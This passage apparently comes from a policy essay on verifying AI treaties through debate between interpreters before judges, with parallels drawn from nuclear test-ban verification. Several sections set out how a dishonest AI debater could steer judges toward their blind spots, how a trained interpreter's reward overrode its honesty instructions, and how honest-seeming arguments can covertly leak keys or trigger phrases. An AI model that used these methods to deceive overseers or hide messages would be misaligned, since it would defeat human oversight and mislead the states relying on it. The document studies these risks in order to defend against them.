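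Some of these tricks would be easy to block in an inspection. An interpreter could not invent a measurement if the judges accepted only entries from the facility's shared log. Barnes and colleagues limited a whole argument to 250 characters, which is far less than Bob's 150 words. However, the DeepMind researchers warn that short limits also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, and errors about networks are likely to be subtle.

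Telling the interpreters to be honest would not achieve much. In one version of the experiment, Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. After training, the reward had overridden these instructions, and Bob objected to nearly everything, just as it did when told to argue against Alice.

The researchers used the correct answers to train another version of Bob to convince the judge of the true verdict. It learned very slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. An honest interpreter may similarly know what a feature does but be unable to persuade the judges.

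All this evidence comes from AI judges. Human judges may recognize a fake comment attributed to the judge, but they have other weaknesses, which a state could look for in thousands of practice debates.

### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Judges' mistakes can be random, as when a tired judge misreads a table, or systematic, as when most people get the same question wrong in the same way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the two because asking more people reduces only random errors. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 judges will be right about 98% of the time. If instead 30% of questions mislead everyone, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

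Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Debate makes these errors more dangerous because it narrows a large dispute to one small question, and the debaters influence which question that is. A dishonest debater could win even if judges are usually right, provided it can steer the debate to a question they reliably get wrong.

Suppose that the judges are systematically wrong about 1% of the possible cruxes. If someone picked the crux at random, they would give the wrong verdict 1% of the time. But if a dishonest interpreter can steer the debate towards any of 200 cruxes, and knows the judges' weaknesses, the chance that at least one of the 200 will mislead them is

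1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

When two features do the same job, switching one off can change nothing even though the network uses it. Many people would assume that the network doesn't use it. If F, the disputed feature, had such a backup, A's interpreter could offer to stake the whole debate on switching F off, and the result would seem to clear the network. B's interpreter would then have to explain the backup to judges who thought the test had settled the dispute.

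Li and colleagues' sensitivity protocol draws the final sub-claim at random, so the debaters can't choose it. This helps, but a dishonest Alice still writes the list that the protocol draws from.

### What a jury can repair

Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a jury, because people with different backgrounds may have different blind spots. If a single judge is wrong on 1% of cruxes, the dishonest interpreter has an 87% chance of finding one of them among 200. If three judges each have that error rate but err independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of cruxes, and the chance falls to about 6%. But the chance is still about 64% if half of each judge's blind spots are common to all three, so a jury helps only as far as its members make different mistakes.

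In the study with 507 judges, voting in groups of three gave the highest accuracy. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members had not met. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In separate groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion did more harm among AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three copies of one model became less accurate (from 49.0% to 44.0%) when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong. Panels that mixed different models and personalities showed the opposite pattern, and those with seven judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and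 the personalities together, so they can't say which caused the difference.

These results favour a secret vote before any discussion, with no requirement to agree. *Jagged Judges* identifies the size of the majority as a signal of how stable an AI jury's verdict is. If the same holds for people, the states could treat a 3 to 2 vote as undecided and settle the matter by the burden of proof.

Weighting votes by confidence is riskier, although it produced the best figure in the study. Those judges were paid volunteers with no stake in the answer, but a judge who wanted A to win would claim to be 100% sure. Averaging the judges' probabilities has the same problem, since one extreme answer can shift the result. Taking the median would limit the effect of exaggeration.

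### Preparing judges for an inspection

Judges may favour their own country without meaning to. Kate Falkenstien found that judges at the World Universities Debating Championships were biased towards teams from their own nation. Those judges had little at stake beyond national pride, but a judge in an inspection might also be worried about a career or a security clearance.

As a precaution, the facility could hide which answer helps which state by replacing the names of countries with letters. The judges don't need to know who owns the network to decide whether F is active on a set of messages. This works best for narrow cruxes about measurements. If the question were about attacks on a particular power grid, the judges would probably guess which state each answer helps.

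The subject itself is a greater obstacle. The questions about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft were hard because people lacked facts, and a debater could supply them in a sentence or two. A judge in an inspection would have to understand what an intervention is, why random comparisons matter and how a probe can mislead. Experts in interpretability understand these things, but they may favour certain methods and share the blind spots of their field.

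The judges could practise on small networks in which a third country had planted hidden objectives. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a formula that could be used for this:

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds requested. A judge who is 80% sure of the right answer loses 0.32 points, and one who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses 6.6. The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

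Practice debates could also reveal whether a judge favors the home side. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time if impartial, but votes for the home side regardless of the arguments in half of all debates. In 20 practice debates where the home side is wrong, this judge would be right about 7 times, while an equally skilled impartial judge would be right about 14 times. A judge who knew the purpose of the practice debates could judge them fairly and vote for the home side later, so they would have to look like real ones.

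### Who should sit on the panel

The states could appoint a neutral panel or a mixed one with judges from both countries. The table shows how often each type of panel would be right, assuming that judges make independent mistakes and are right 70% of the time when impartial, which is roughly the accuracy after debate in the COVID-19 study. A half-loyal judge votes for the home side in half of all cases, whatever the arguments, and a fully loyal judge does so in every case.

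| Panel | All impartial | National judges half loyal | National judges fully loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neutral judges | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| One from each state, one neutral | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| One from each state, three neutral | 84% | 80% | 78% |

Loyal judges from opposite sides cancel each other out, which limits the damage they do but leaves fewer judges to decide the debate. If only one judge is neutral, that judge has the casting vote and is an obvious target for bribes and threats. With three neutral judges, the national judges do no harm even if they always vote for their own side, and they help somewhat if they don't.

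National judges might also make the panel's mistakes more varied, since they learned their subject in different places. They could warn their colleagues about a misleading test once everyone had cast a first vote. They would also see for themselves that nobody had rigged the debate.

A panel of only neutral judges avoids divided loyalties, if such judges exist. Many countries depend on one of the two states for trade, security or AI systems. Countries that depend on neither may have few people who can follow an argument about features and interventions. Training all the neutral judges on the same course would solve this lack of expertise, but it might give them the same blind spots.

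In a third arrangement, two national panels would watch the same debate and report separately to their own governments. Neither panel's verdict would bind the other state, so panelists would have less reason to vote for their own side. Each government would presumably want the truth, at least in private, because B needs to know whether the network is a threat and A needs to know whether its own network has an aim that nobody intended.

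The main danger here is that judges on the same panel may share a wrong belief. In the study with 507 judges, the researchers also compared groups of three by what most of their members believed about the general topic. After the debate, groups in which most members held the correct belief voted correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held the wrong one. The two national panels could resemble these groups if B's judges suspect the network and A's judges trust it. If so, and if the panels' mistakes were independent, they would reach the same verdict in only 44% of disputes, and that verdict would be right 78% of the time. In another 49% of disputes, each panel would confirm what its own government already believed. In the remaining 7%, each would contradict it.

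For a single verdict, a panel with a neutral majority and one judge from each state looks like the best choice on these figures. A and B could still each send a national panel to watch. If both national panels agreed with the verdict, the two states would have a reason to believe it even if they did not trust the neutral judges.

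## What the debate reveals about the network

B's interpreter must be able to read the network's weights to search for a hidden objective, but A wants to protect the weights most of all. With a copy of them, B could run the network, build on it and look for inputs that make it fail. The debate adds to the risk, because the judges also learn something about the network from every argument or measurement that helps them.

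B has secrets too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an owner who sees the tests in advance can train a model to pass them. Ideally, then, the judges would learn only the answer to the crux.

### Proofs that keep a secret

Cryptographers formalize this ideal as a zero-knowledge proof, from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. More exactly, the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of everything it saw without the prover's help. Witness hiding is a weaker property that allows the verifier to learn something about the secret data (the witness), but not enough to recover all of it or to find other data that would pass the same check.

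Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims of the form

∃w D(x, w) = 1

where w is the secret, x is public information and D is a calculation that both sides can inspect. If D is pure arithmetic, the problem is largely solved in principle. Chiesa and colleagues list existing zero-knowledge systems that prove what a neural network computed, how a developer trained it, or that a private model passes an audit.

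The activation test for F is just arithmetic once the states agree on the 1,600 messages and on which pattern of activity counts as F. A could prove the four percentages for weights that match its commitment without showing B the weights. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, 1,600 messages of the same length would take about 15 days on one chip, or about a day on 15 chips.

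One complication is that these systems calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those the network produces on ordinary AI chips. Another is that the systems usually reveal the network's layout, such as how many layers it has.

A more basic limit is that a zero-knowledge proof only confirms something A has already worked out, so it does not help B's interpreter find F. The test of F's effect on the advice raises a different problem if human experts have to grade the repairs, because the calculation then depends on answers from outside it.

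### Claims that nobody can check in secret

Researchers call such an outside source of answers, which could be a person, a laboratory or a database, an oracle. In one of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, a company has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that it works, without revealing the molecule. The partner could order a laboratory test, but would need a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure.

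They use a table of random zeros and ones to show that this can be unavoidable. Suppose the table has 20 columns and 2²⁰ rows, about a million. A claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. Anyone may look up an entry but has to name its row to do so. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed.

About 37% of such tables have no row of zeros. The argument compares an honest prover with one that cheats on a table of this kind:

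1. The honest prover knows a row of zeros and convinces the judge that it exists.
2. The cheat picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros, and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that were true.
3. The judge should accept the honest prover and reject the cheat, although the messages are the same.
4. The real table and the pretended one differ only in the chosen row, so the judge has to look up an entry in that row. To do this, it has to know which row it is.

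A judge who can reliably tell the two cases apart must therefore learn the secret from the honest prover, which violates even witness hiding. The judge could read an entire 20-column table, so the proof uses tables far too large to read in full. Giving the judge more time does not help as long as the table remains too large to read in full.

A second debater does not help either. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the prover knows it, the opponent and the judge may share what they learn, so Chiesa and colleagues treat them as a single verifier, which has the same problem as the judge with the table.

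B's interpreter reads the weights inside the facility. The debate protocol cannot stop it from passing them on, so the facility has to provide all the protection. Keeping B's interpreter outside would prevent it from searching the network.

The theorem covers one artificial calculation with a random oracle, in which an answer about one row reveals nothing about any other, whereas human judgement is more regular. The theorem rules out a method that works for every calculation, but an inspection might still avoid the problem. In the dispute over F, the risk is greatest for A's training data. If A says that a set of documents gives an innocent explanation for F, an expert has to read them to check.

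### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues get around their own result by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check, and here it covers both the question and the answer. A would question the expert privately and collect the signed answers. It would then give the judges a zero-knowledge proof that it has documents and validly signed answers that together establish its claim. Checking a signature is ordinary arithmetic, so the judges never have to ask the expert about the documents.

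The method works for any calculation that consults an oracle, and the judges' check stays short however long the calculation is. It works even if the opponent is dishonest, and even if a few wrong answers would change the conclusion. It could even help verify that something is absent, for example that none of ten billion training documents teaches the network to treat users from B differently. Somebody would still have to examine and sign for all ten billion documents, but the judges would not have to do it themselves.

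Both states have to trust the signer. B must trust it to sign only genuine answers and to guard its key, since anyone who stole the key could sign false ones. A must trust it to keep the documents secret, because it sees every question. If B appointed the signer, A would be showing its documents to B. If A appointed the signer, B would have no reason to believe the answers. The states would need a neutral expert, or hardware that both trust to run an AI model and sign what it produces.

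### Honest arguments that carry other information

A debater can also give secrets away without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants people to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly by choosing evidence that the bridge is unsafe which also points to poor maintenance.

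They measure this effect in doubly-efficient debate. At each step of a long calculation, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can object if she is too far off. Suppose Alice wants to reveal a hidden fact unrelated to the question. She adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability if the fact is true, and subtracts it if the fact is false. The debate record then contains slightly more or slightly fewer ones than it should.

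The information that leaks grows at least in proportion to

h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is how uncertain the hidden fact was to begin with, in bits, and T is the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles this amount, until the fact is out. Doubling the shift quadruples it.

A larger shift is also easier for Bob to catch, so Alice has to weigh the leak against her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues show that she loses almost nothing if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d = 150K and K measures how strongly errors in single judgements affect the final answer. With K = 1, this allows a shift of just under 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T would reach 1 only after nearly six million rounds. A debate can run that long when each round is one step of a computer's calculation, but two interpreters that argue for ten rounds would leak practically nothing this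 way.

Ordinary language gives a debater much more freedom. Suppose B's interpreter can choose among 1,024 equally convincing messages each time it needs an example. Each choice can convey 10 bits to someone in B who knows the code, so 13 honest examples are enough to pass on a 128-bit cryptographic key.

Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also be able to object to a pattern in Alice's errors. He would average the errors over the last W rounds, keeping track of their direction. Random errors mostly cancel out in this average, so a steady shift becomes visible. If the shift is at least 1/(d√W), a biased Alice wins less than 1% of the time, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. With K = 1, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400.

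The check makes more work for the judge, who has to verify a whole window of reports instead of one. It would also miss a debater that shifted its reports up and down in a prearranged pattern, since the shifts would average close to zero. It also needs a correct value to compare each report with, and there is no single correct choice of example. An inspection would do better to remove the choice. The judges could draw the messages by lot, and the interpreters could file their claims on a form with a few blanks, such as "F is active on at least __% of messages from __."

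### How arms inspectors protect warhead designs

Nuclear inspectors have tried to resolve a similar conflict for decades. The owner of a warhead has to prove that it is genuine without revealing its design, for example before dismantling it. American and Soviet negotiators partly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that researchers have still not fully formulated a protocol that meets both requirements.

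One approach is an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements of the warhead but shows the inspector only whether it passed. The states then have to trust the barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the barrier's chips may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to show. Neither state can be sure that the other has not hidden something among them.

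Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without digital parts. It has about 500 components, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough to X-ray or take apart. The device counts neutrons that pass through the object at a few agreed energies and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of its components carry the full signal from the detector. It could tell plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. The researchers have not worked out how to certify the detector, the power supply or the cables, or where the parts should come from.

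A second approach avoids recording the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) compares a warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine, using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Suppose a detector would record 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it and 500 behind the reference warhead. The owner secretly loads the detector that goes behind the warhead with 700 bubbles beforehand. If the inspected warhead is identical to the reference, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, whatever the warheads' design.

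The owner could try to load the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the loaded sets to the reference and the inspected warheads. With ten warheads and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, cheating goes undetected at most 19% of the time. Repeating the test once reduces this to about 4%.

This also suggests who could supply the equipment. The owner may fear a hidden recorder in the inspector's equipment, while the inspector may fear that the owner's detectors are rigged. Philippe and colleagues let the owner make the detectors, and the inspector picks which ones to use and takes others home for testing. This works because the detectors are simple and contain no electronics. So far, they have tried the method only on aluminium and steel cubes. The secrecy also depends on the owner's honesty, since a fake leaves an uneven pattern that reveals something about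 the objects, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

Neither approach can show what a network is built to do. Both compare an object with a reference, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every such measurement depends on an authentic reference. Two networks are easy to compare because identical weights give identical fingerprints, but no state has a reference network that everyone knows to be free of hidden objectives. The comparison becomes useful after an inspection, when A could show, without exposing the weights again, that it deploys the network the judges cleared.

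### A sealed room for the interpreters

The facility in Cankaya's draft is a large information barrier, and its computers have to be far more complicated than 500 analog parts. Researchers have managed to hide flaws in a chip by changing only its chemical doping, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore has the states jointly inspect simple optical parts that control where information goes, instead of relying on chips that both states trust.

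When one of B's computers sends a result out of the room, a glass splitter copies the light so that A sees the same signal. A's equipment then resends the signal at a different time, which removes anything B might have hidden in the timing or the wavelength. A second splitter lets B check that A changed nothing else.

B's computers could still leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, so that the three groups of computers disagree and nothing comes out. Cankaya suggests limiting how many such faults the states will tolerate. Even a few leaked bits could matter in a room where B's machines handle A's weights.

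How much leaked bits matter depends on the secret. A network with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each contains eight trillion bits, which nobody could smuggle out a few at a time. But a ten-word trigger phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words takes just over 156 bits. Cankaya cites one system, Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 79 answers could convey the whole phrase.

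The cross-check between computers works well for measurements, because all three groups can run the same network on the same messages, but it works badly for arguments. To reproduce what B's interpreter wrote, A's computers would have to run that interpreter, and B may want to hide its methods. If B withholds the interpreter, A has to release text that it cannot reproduce. The form with blanks would at least limit how much such text could conceal.

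After the debate, A would want proof that nothing in the room still holds its weights, including the interpreter that read them. Cankaya describes filling a computer's memory with random data and then asking for samples from random positions. A machine still holding other data would not have room for all the random data. This takes tens of minutes for a cluster's working memory and hours for its drives. It also erases the interpreter, so the states would have to finish any cross-examination first.

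Commercial hardware offers an easier but weaker alternative. Confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support, lets a computer work on data that its operator cannot read. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A single neutral site would be easier to guard than many separate rooms, but A would have to let its weights leave the country. Cankaya's room could be in A's own data centre, but B would then have to watch the building closely.

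### What the judges need to see of F

The judges can decide the dispute over F without seeing the weights. But a judge from B can memorise whatever the panel sees, so A should assume that B will learn everything in the second column of this table.

| Evidence | What the judges see | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the commitment | Match or no match | Nothing about the weights beyond the match |
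| Activation test | Four percentages | How reliably the network recognises users from B |
| Test with F switched off | Eight scores | How good the network is at repairs, and what F does to them |
| Individual replies | The network's advice | Which security weaknesses it misses |
| Training examples | Documents from A's data | A's sources and training methods |

The first three kinds of evidence reveal little. Each percentage or score is a count out of 400, so it can take 401 values and carries at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 bits. The 12 figures together carry at most 104 bits. If the judges draw the messages by lot, neither interpreter can choose what those bits convey.

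It seems well worth releasing more than one bit from the activation test. If the test showed only whether F is active much more often on messages from B, the judges could not tell whether F responds to all messages from B or only to the translated ones.

In this dispute, programmers in B already use the network, so B can collect as many replies as it likes, and the 22-point gap reveals nothing new about the network. If it were a secret military network with no outside users, the individual replies would be more sensitive, because each would show B something about what the network can do. The judges might then have to settle for scores from automatic tests.

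Training examples are the most harmful evidence for A to reveal, but once B has shown the gap, A's best defence may be a set of training documents that give an innocent explanation for it. A neutral expert could read the documents and sign an answer, if A trusts the expert to keep them secret. If no such expert exists, A must either show part of its training data to a rival or lose a debate in which it is right.

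## What a verdict can settle between states

Suppose that 10% of the networks in dispute violate the agreement, and that a debate gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the network is guilty or clean. (Michael and colleagues' judges managed 84%, on short stories.) Out of 1,000 disputes, 100 involve a real violation, and the judges find 80 of these. They also condemn 180 of the 900 clean networks. The chance that a "violation" verdict is correct is therefore

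80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

The judges clear 720 clean networks and 20 guilty ones, so after a "clean" verdict the chance of a violation is 20/740, or about 3%. A guilty verdict here is a good reason to investigate further but a poor reason for sanctions, because the network is still more likely to be clean than guilty.

The two governments would probably not start from 10% either. If State B thinks a violation is 50% likely, a "clean" verdict lowers its estimate to 20%. If State A thinks a violation is 1% likely, a "violation" verdict raises its estimate to about 4%. B would therefore be more suspicious after a "clean" verdict than A would be after a "violation" verdict. One debate of this accuracy can't bring the two governments to the same belief, but it can settle what each must do for the other if they agreed beforehand on what each verdict would require.

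Several cruxes would help a lot if their errors were independent. Each "violation" result would then multiply the odds of a violation by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so odds of 1 to 9 would become 4 to 9, then 16 to 9, then 64 to 9. But cruxes from one debate share the same interpreters, judges and tools. If the agreed way of switching off F damages the network, every crux that relies on it may give a wrong result. The last column of the table assumes that each crux is still right 80% of the time, but that half of the errors come from a shared fault that makes every crux wrong.

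| Cruxes, all pointing to a violation | Chance of a violation, independent errors | Chance of a violation, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |

The values in the last column eventually fall because tests that share a fault always agree, while five separate tests that are each fairly reliable will often include one that disagrees.

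### The quarrel over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long dispute of this kind about nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, although they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

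American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the waves that reached stations abroad. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the conversion:

magnitude = A + B log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

The first two constants came from explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Sahara. The dispute was about the third term. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb looks bigger there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

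The US government kept its own constants secret, but Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published a value of 0.79 for B and put the overall bias at 0.4 to 0.5 magnitude units. Leaving out a correction of 0.4 would multiply the estimated yield by

10^(0.4/0.79) ≈ 3.2

so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 480. With half the correction, it would still look like 270.

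According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit as soon as the treaty took effect, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which denied the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary. To be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, it chose a value about half as large as the data suggested, and the United States adopted roughly that value. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

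The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that Soviet tests once estimated at 300 kilotons became legal only because the Carter administration changed its assumptions, and that within a year new tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The accusers had reason to distrust a correction that came after their accusation and cleared the Soviet Union, but the evidence from Alaska was older than the treaty.

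They also argued from uncertainty. Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. When members of Congress asked the director of the US arms control agency in 1988 why he considered violations likely, he replied that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which is not evidence that a violation occurred.

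The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests right up to a limit, roughly half of those tests will measure slightly above it by chance.

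The study also explained why a cheat could not rely on random error. Given a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. Two such explosions would both escape about once in 1,600 attempts, and three about once in 64,000. This multiplication works only for random error. If the formula itself underestimated every Soviet test, the third explosion would be no more likely to expose the cheating than the first. Combining methods has the same limit. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, together achieve a factor of

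2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5

but they do nothing about an error that all three share.

The critics of the accusation were not entirely independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) also attributed false claims of cheating to geology, but Evernden had taken part in the study's workshops. The best supporting evidence came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union. Livermore was among the first to examine the whole distribution of Soviet yields, and such studies found the distribution consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

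### What the joint explosions measured

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Reagan administration wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, an American method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The White House said it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988).

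The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. According to the congressional study, seismic methods could do about as well once they were calibrated for the Soviet site. An error of one metre in the CORRTEX cable's distance from the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, and the method was useless for detecting secret tests, because someone had to drill a hole for the cable before the test.

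The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. It cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The second took place in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both governments kept the official yields secret, but Sykes cites a New York Times report that the American and Soviet on-site measurements of the second explosion were 115 and 122 kilotons.

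This gave seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield outsiders had measured on site, the only one Sykes knew of. They could check the disputed correction directly by comparing that yield with the explosion's magnitude. Sykes and a colleague had already worked out a formula for Kazakhstan from explosions elsewhere, corrected for the local rock, and the reported yields agreed with it.

The experiment also helped the two governments reach an agreement. They negotiated rules that allowed both seismic and on-site measurements, and ratified the treaty on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this result to the experiment's success. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that several participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Van der Vink and Paine, however, argue that accuracy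 was never the real obstacle, and that officials who opposed a complete test ban had used the argument about measurement to delay one.

### Shared data that did not end the argument

The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department announced that the test had complied, and the chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below 150. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that CORRTEX, the method the Americans favored, had registered an American "violation", while the supposedly unreliable Soviet seismic method gave 140.

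Both results were consistent with a legal test, since CORRTEX had a 30% margin of error. But American officials had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating. They excused their own test because they knew how large they had made the bomb, and Soviet officials had said the same about their own bombs for years. The measurement did not change what either government believed about its own conduct.

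The experiment also did not clear up the earlier accusations. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the United States stopped calling the violations "likely" but said that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Under the ratification process, each government had also given the other the yields of five earlier tests. Those figures could have helped independent scientists settle the matter, but the United States refused to publish the Soviet ones, even though Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to their release.

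### Why a yield was easier to check than an aim

The dispute about yields had narrowed to one number, the bias correction. Both governments accepted the physics, the unit and the general form of the equation, and an explosion of known size could reveal the number. Several kinds of seismic wave gave partly independent estimates. The waves also travelled beyond the Soviet Union, so foreign scientists could study hundreds of tests without Soviet permission. An inspecting state would have no comparable view of a secret network in a rival's data centre.

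Some cruxes about F come close to this standard. The 22-point gap in the quality of advice has a known margin of error, and the states can measure it again on new messages. But whether the network has a hidden objective does not meet the standard, because there is no unit for measuring a hidden objective and no agreed limit.

Calibration is the hardest part to reproduce. An interpreter that finds 95% of the objectives planted in small practice networks may do much worse on A's network, which differs from them in ways that nobody has measured. Relying on the 95% figure would repeat the mistake of applying the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. The nearest equivalent of the joint experiment would be to plant known objectives in copies of A's own network, inside the sealed facility, and count how many B's interpreter found. This would correct for the network's size and design, but it would not show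 how well the interpreter finds objectives that arise by themselves in training, since nobody knows how to produce those deliberately or can be sure of having found them all.

### Who inspected whom

Bilateral treaties have usually left inspection to the parties. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University of 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. In multilateral treaties, the parties did so in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an existing outside body inspected in 21%.

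Under a mutual inspection arrangement, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every departing truck for a particular missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required.

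These figures support letting each state bring its own interpreter, but not letting a neutral majority decide the verdict, since only three of the bilateral mechanisms relied on an outside body. International bodies have a larger role when one party has challenged another's compliance. They carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that governments find it harder to dismiss such a body's findings as politically motivated. However, thirteen is a small number, and the figures show what treaties provided for, not how well it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that states tend not to make formal challenges when a great power protects the accused.

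### How much doubt is acceptable

No measurement can determine how sure a government must be before it accepts a treaty or accuses a rival. In early 1963, during negotiations for a complete test ban, Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections.

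Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that instruments limit what anyone can reasonably claim, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a nuclear test really can be muffled by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could do this easily, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs. Both sides used genuine science, but neither conclusion followed from the science alone.

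The required accuracy can also change. In 1974 American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough for verifying the 150-kiloton limit. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that many people thought they had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could achieve it.

States deciding whether to act on a verdict must make a political judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be, which no interpreter can make for them. If there is a 31% chance that A's network violates the agreement, acting on the verdict makes sense only if ignoring a real violation is more than 69/31, or about 2.2, times as bad as punishing an innocent state.

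Daley, writing about limits on AI training rather than debates, warns that doubts about compliance can reinforce themselves. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement then demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of espionage. The same could happen after an inconclusive debate. B might demand training records that A had good reason to withhold, then treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

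### What a treaty would have to fix beforehand

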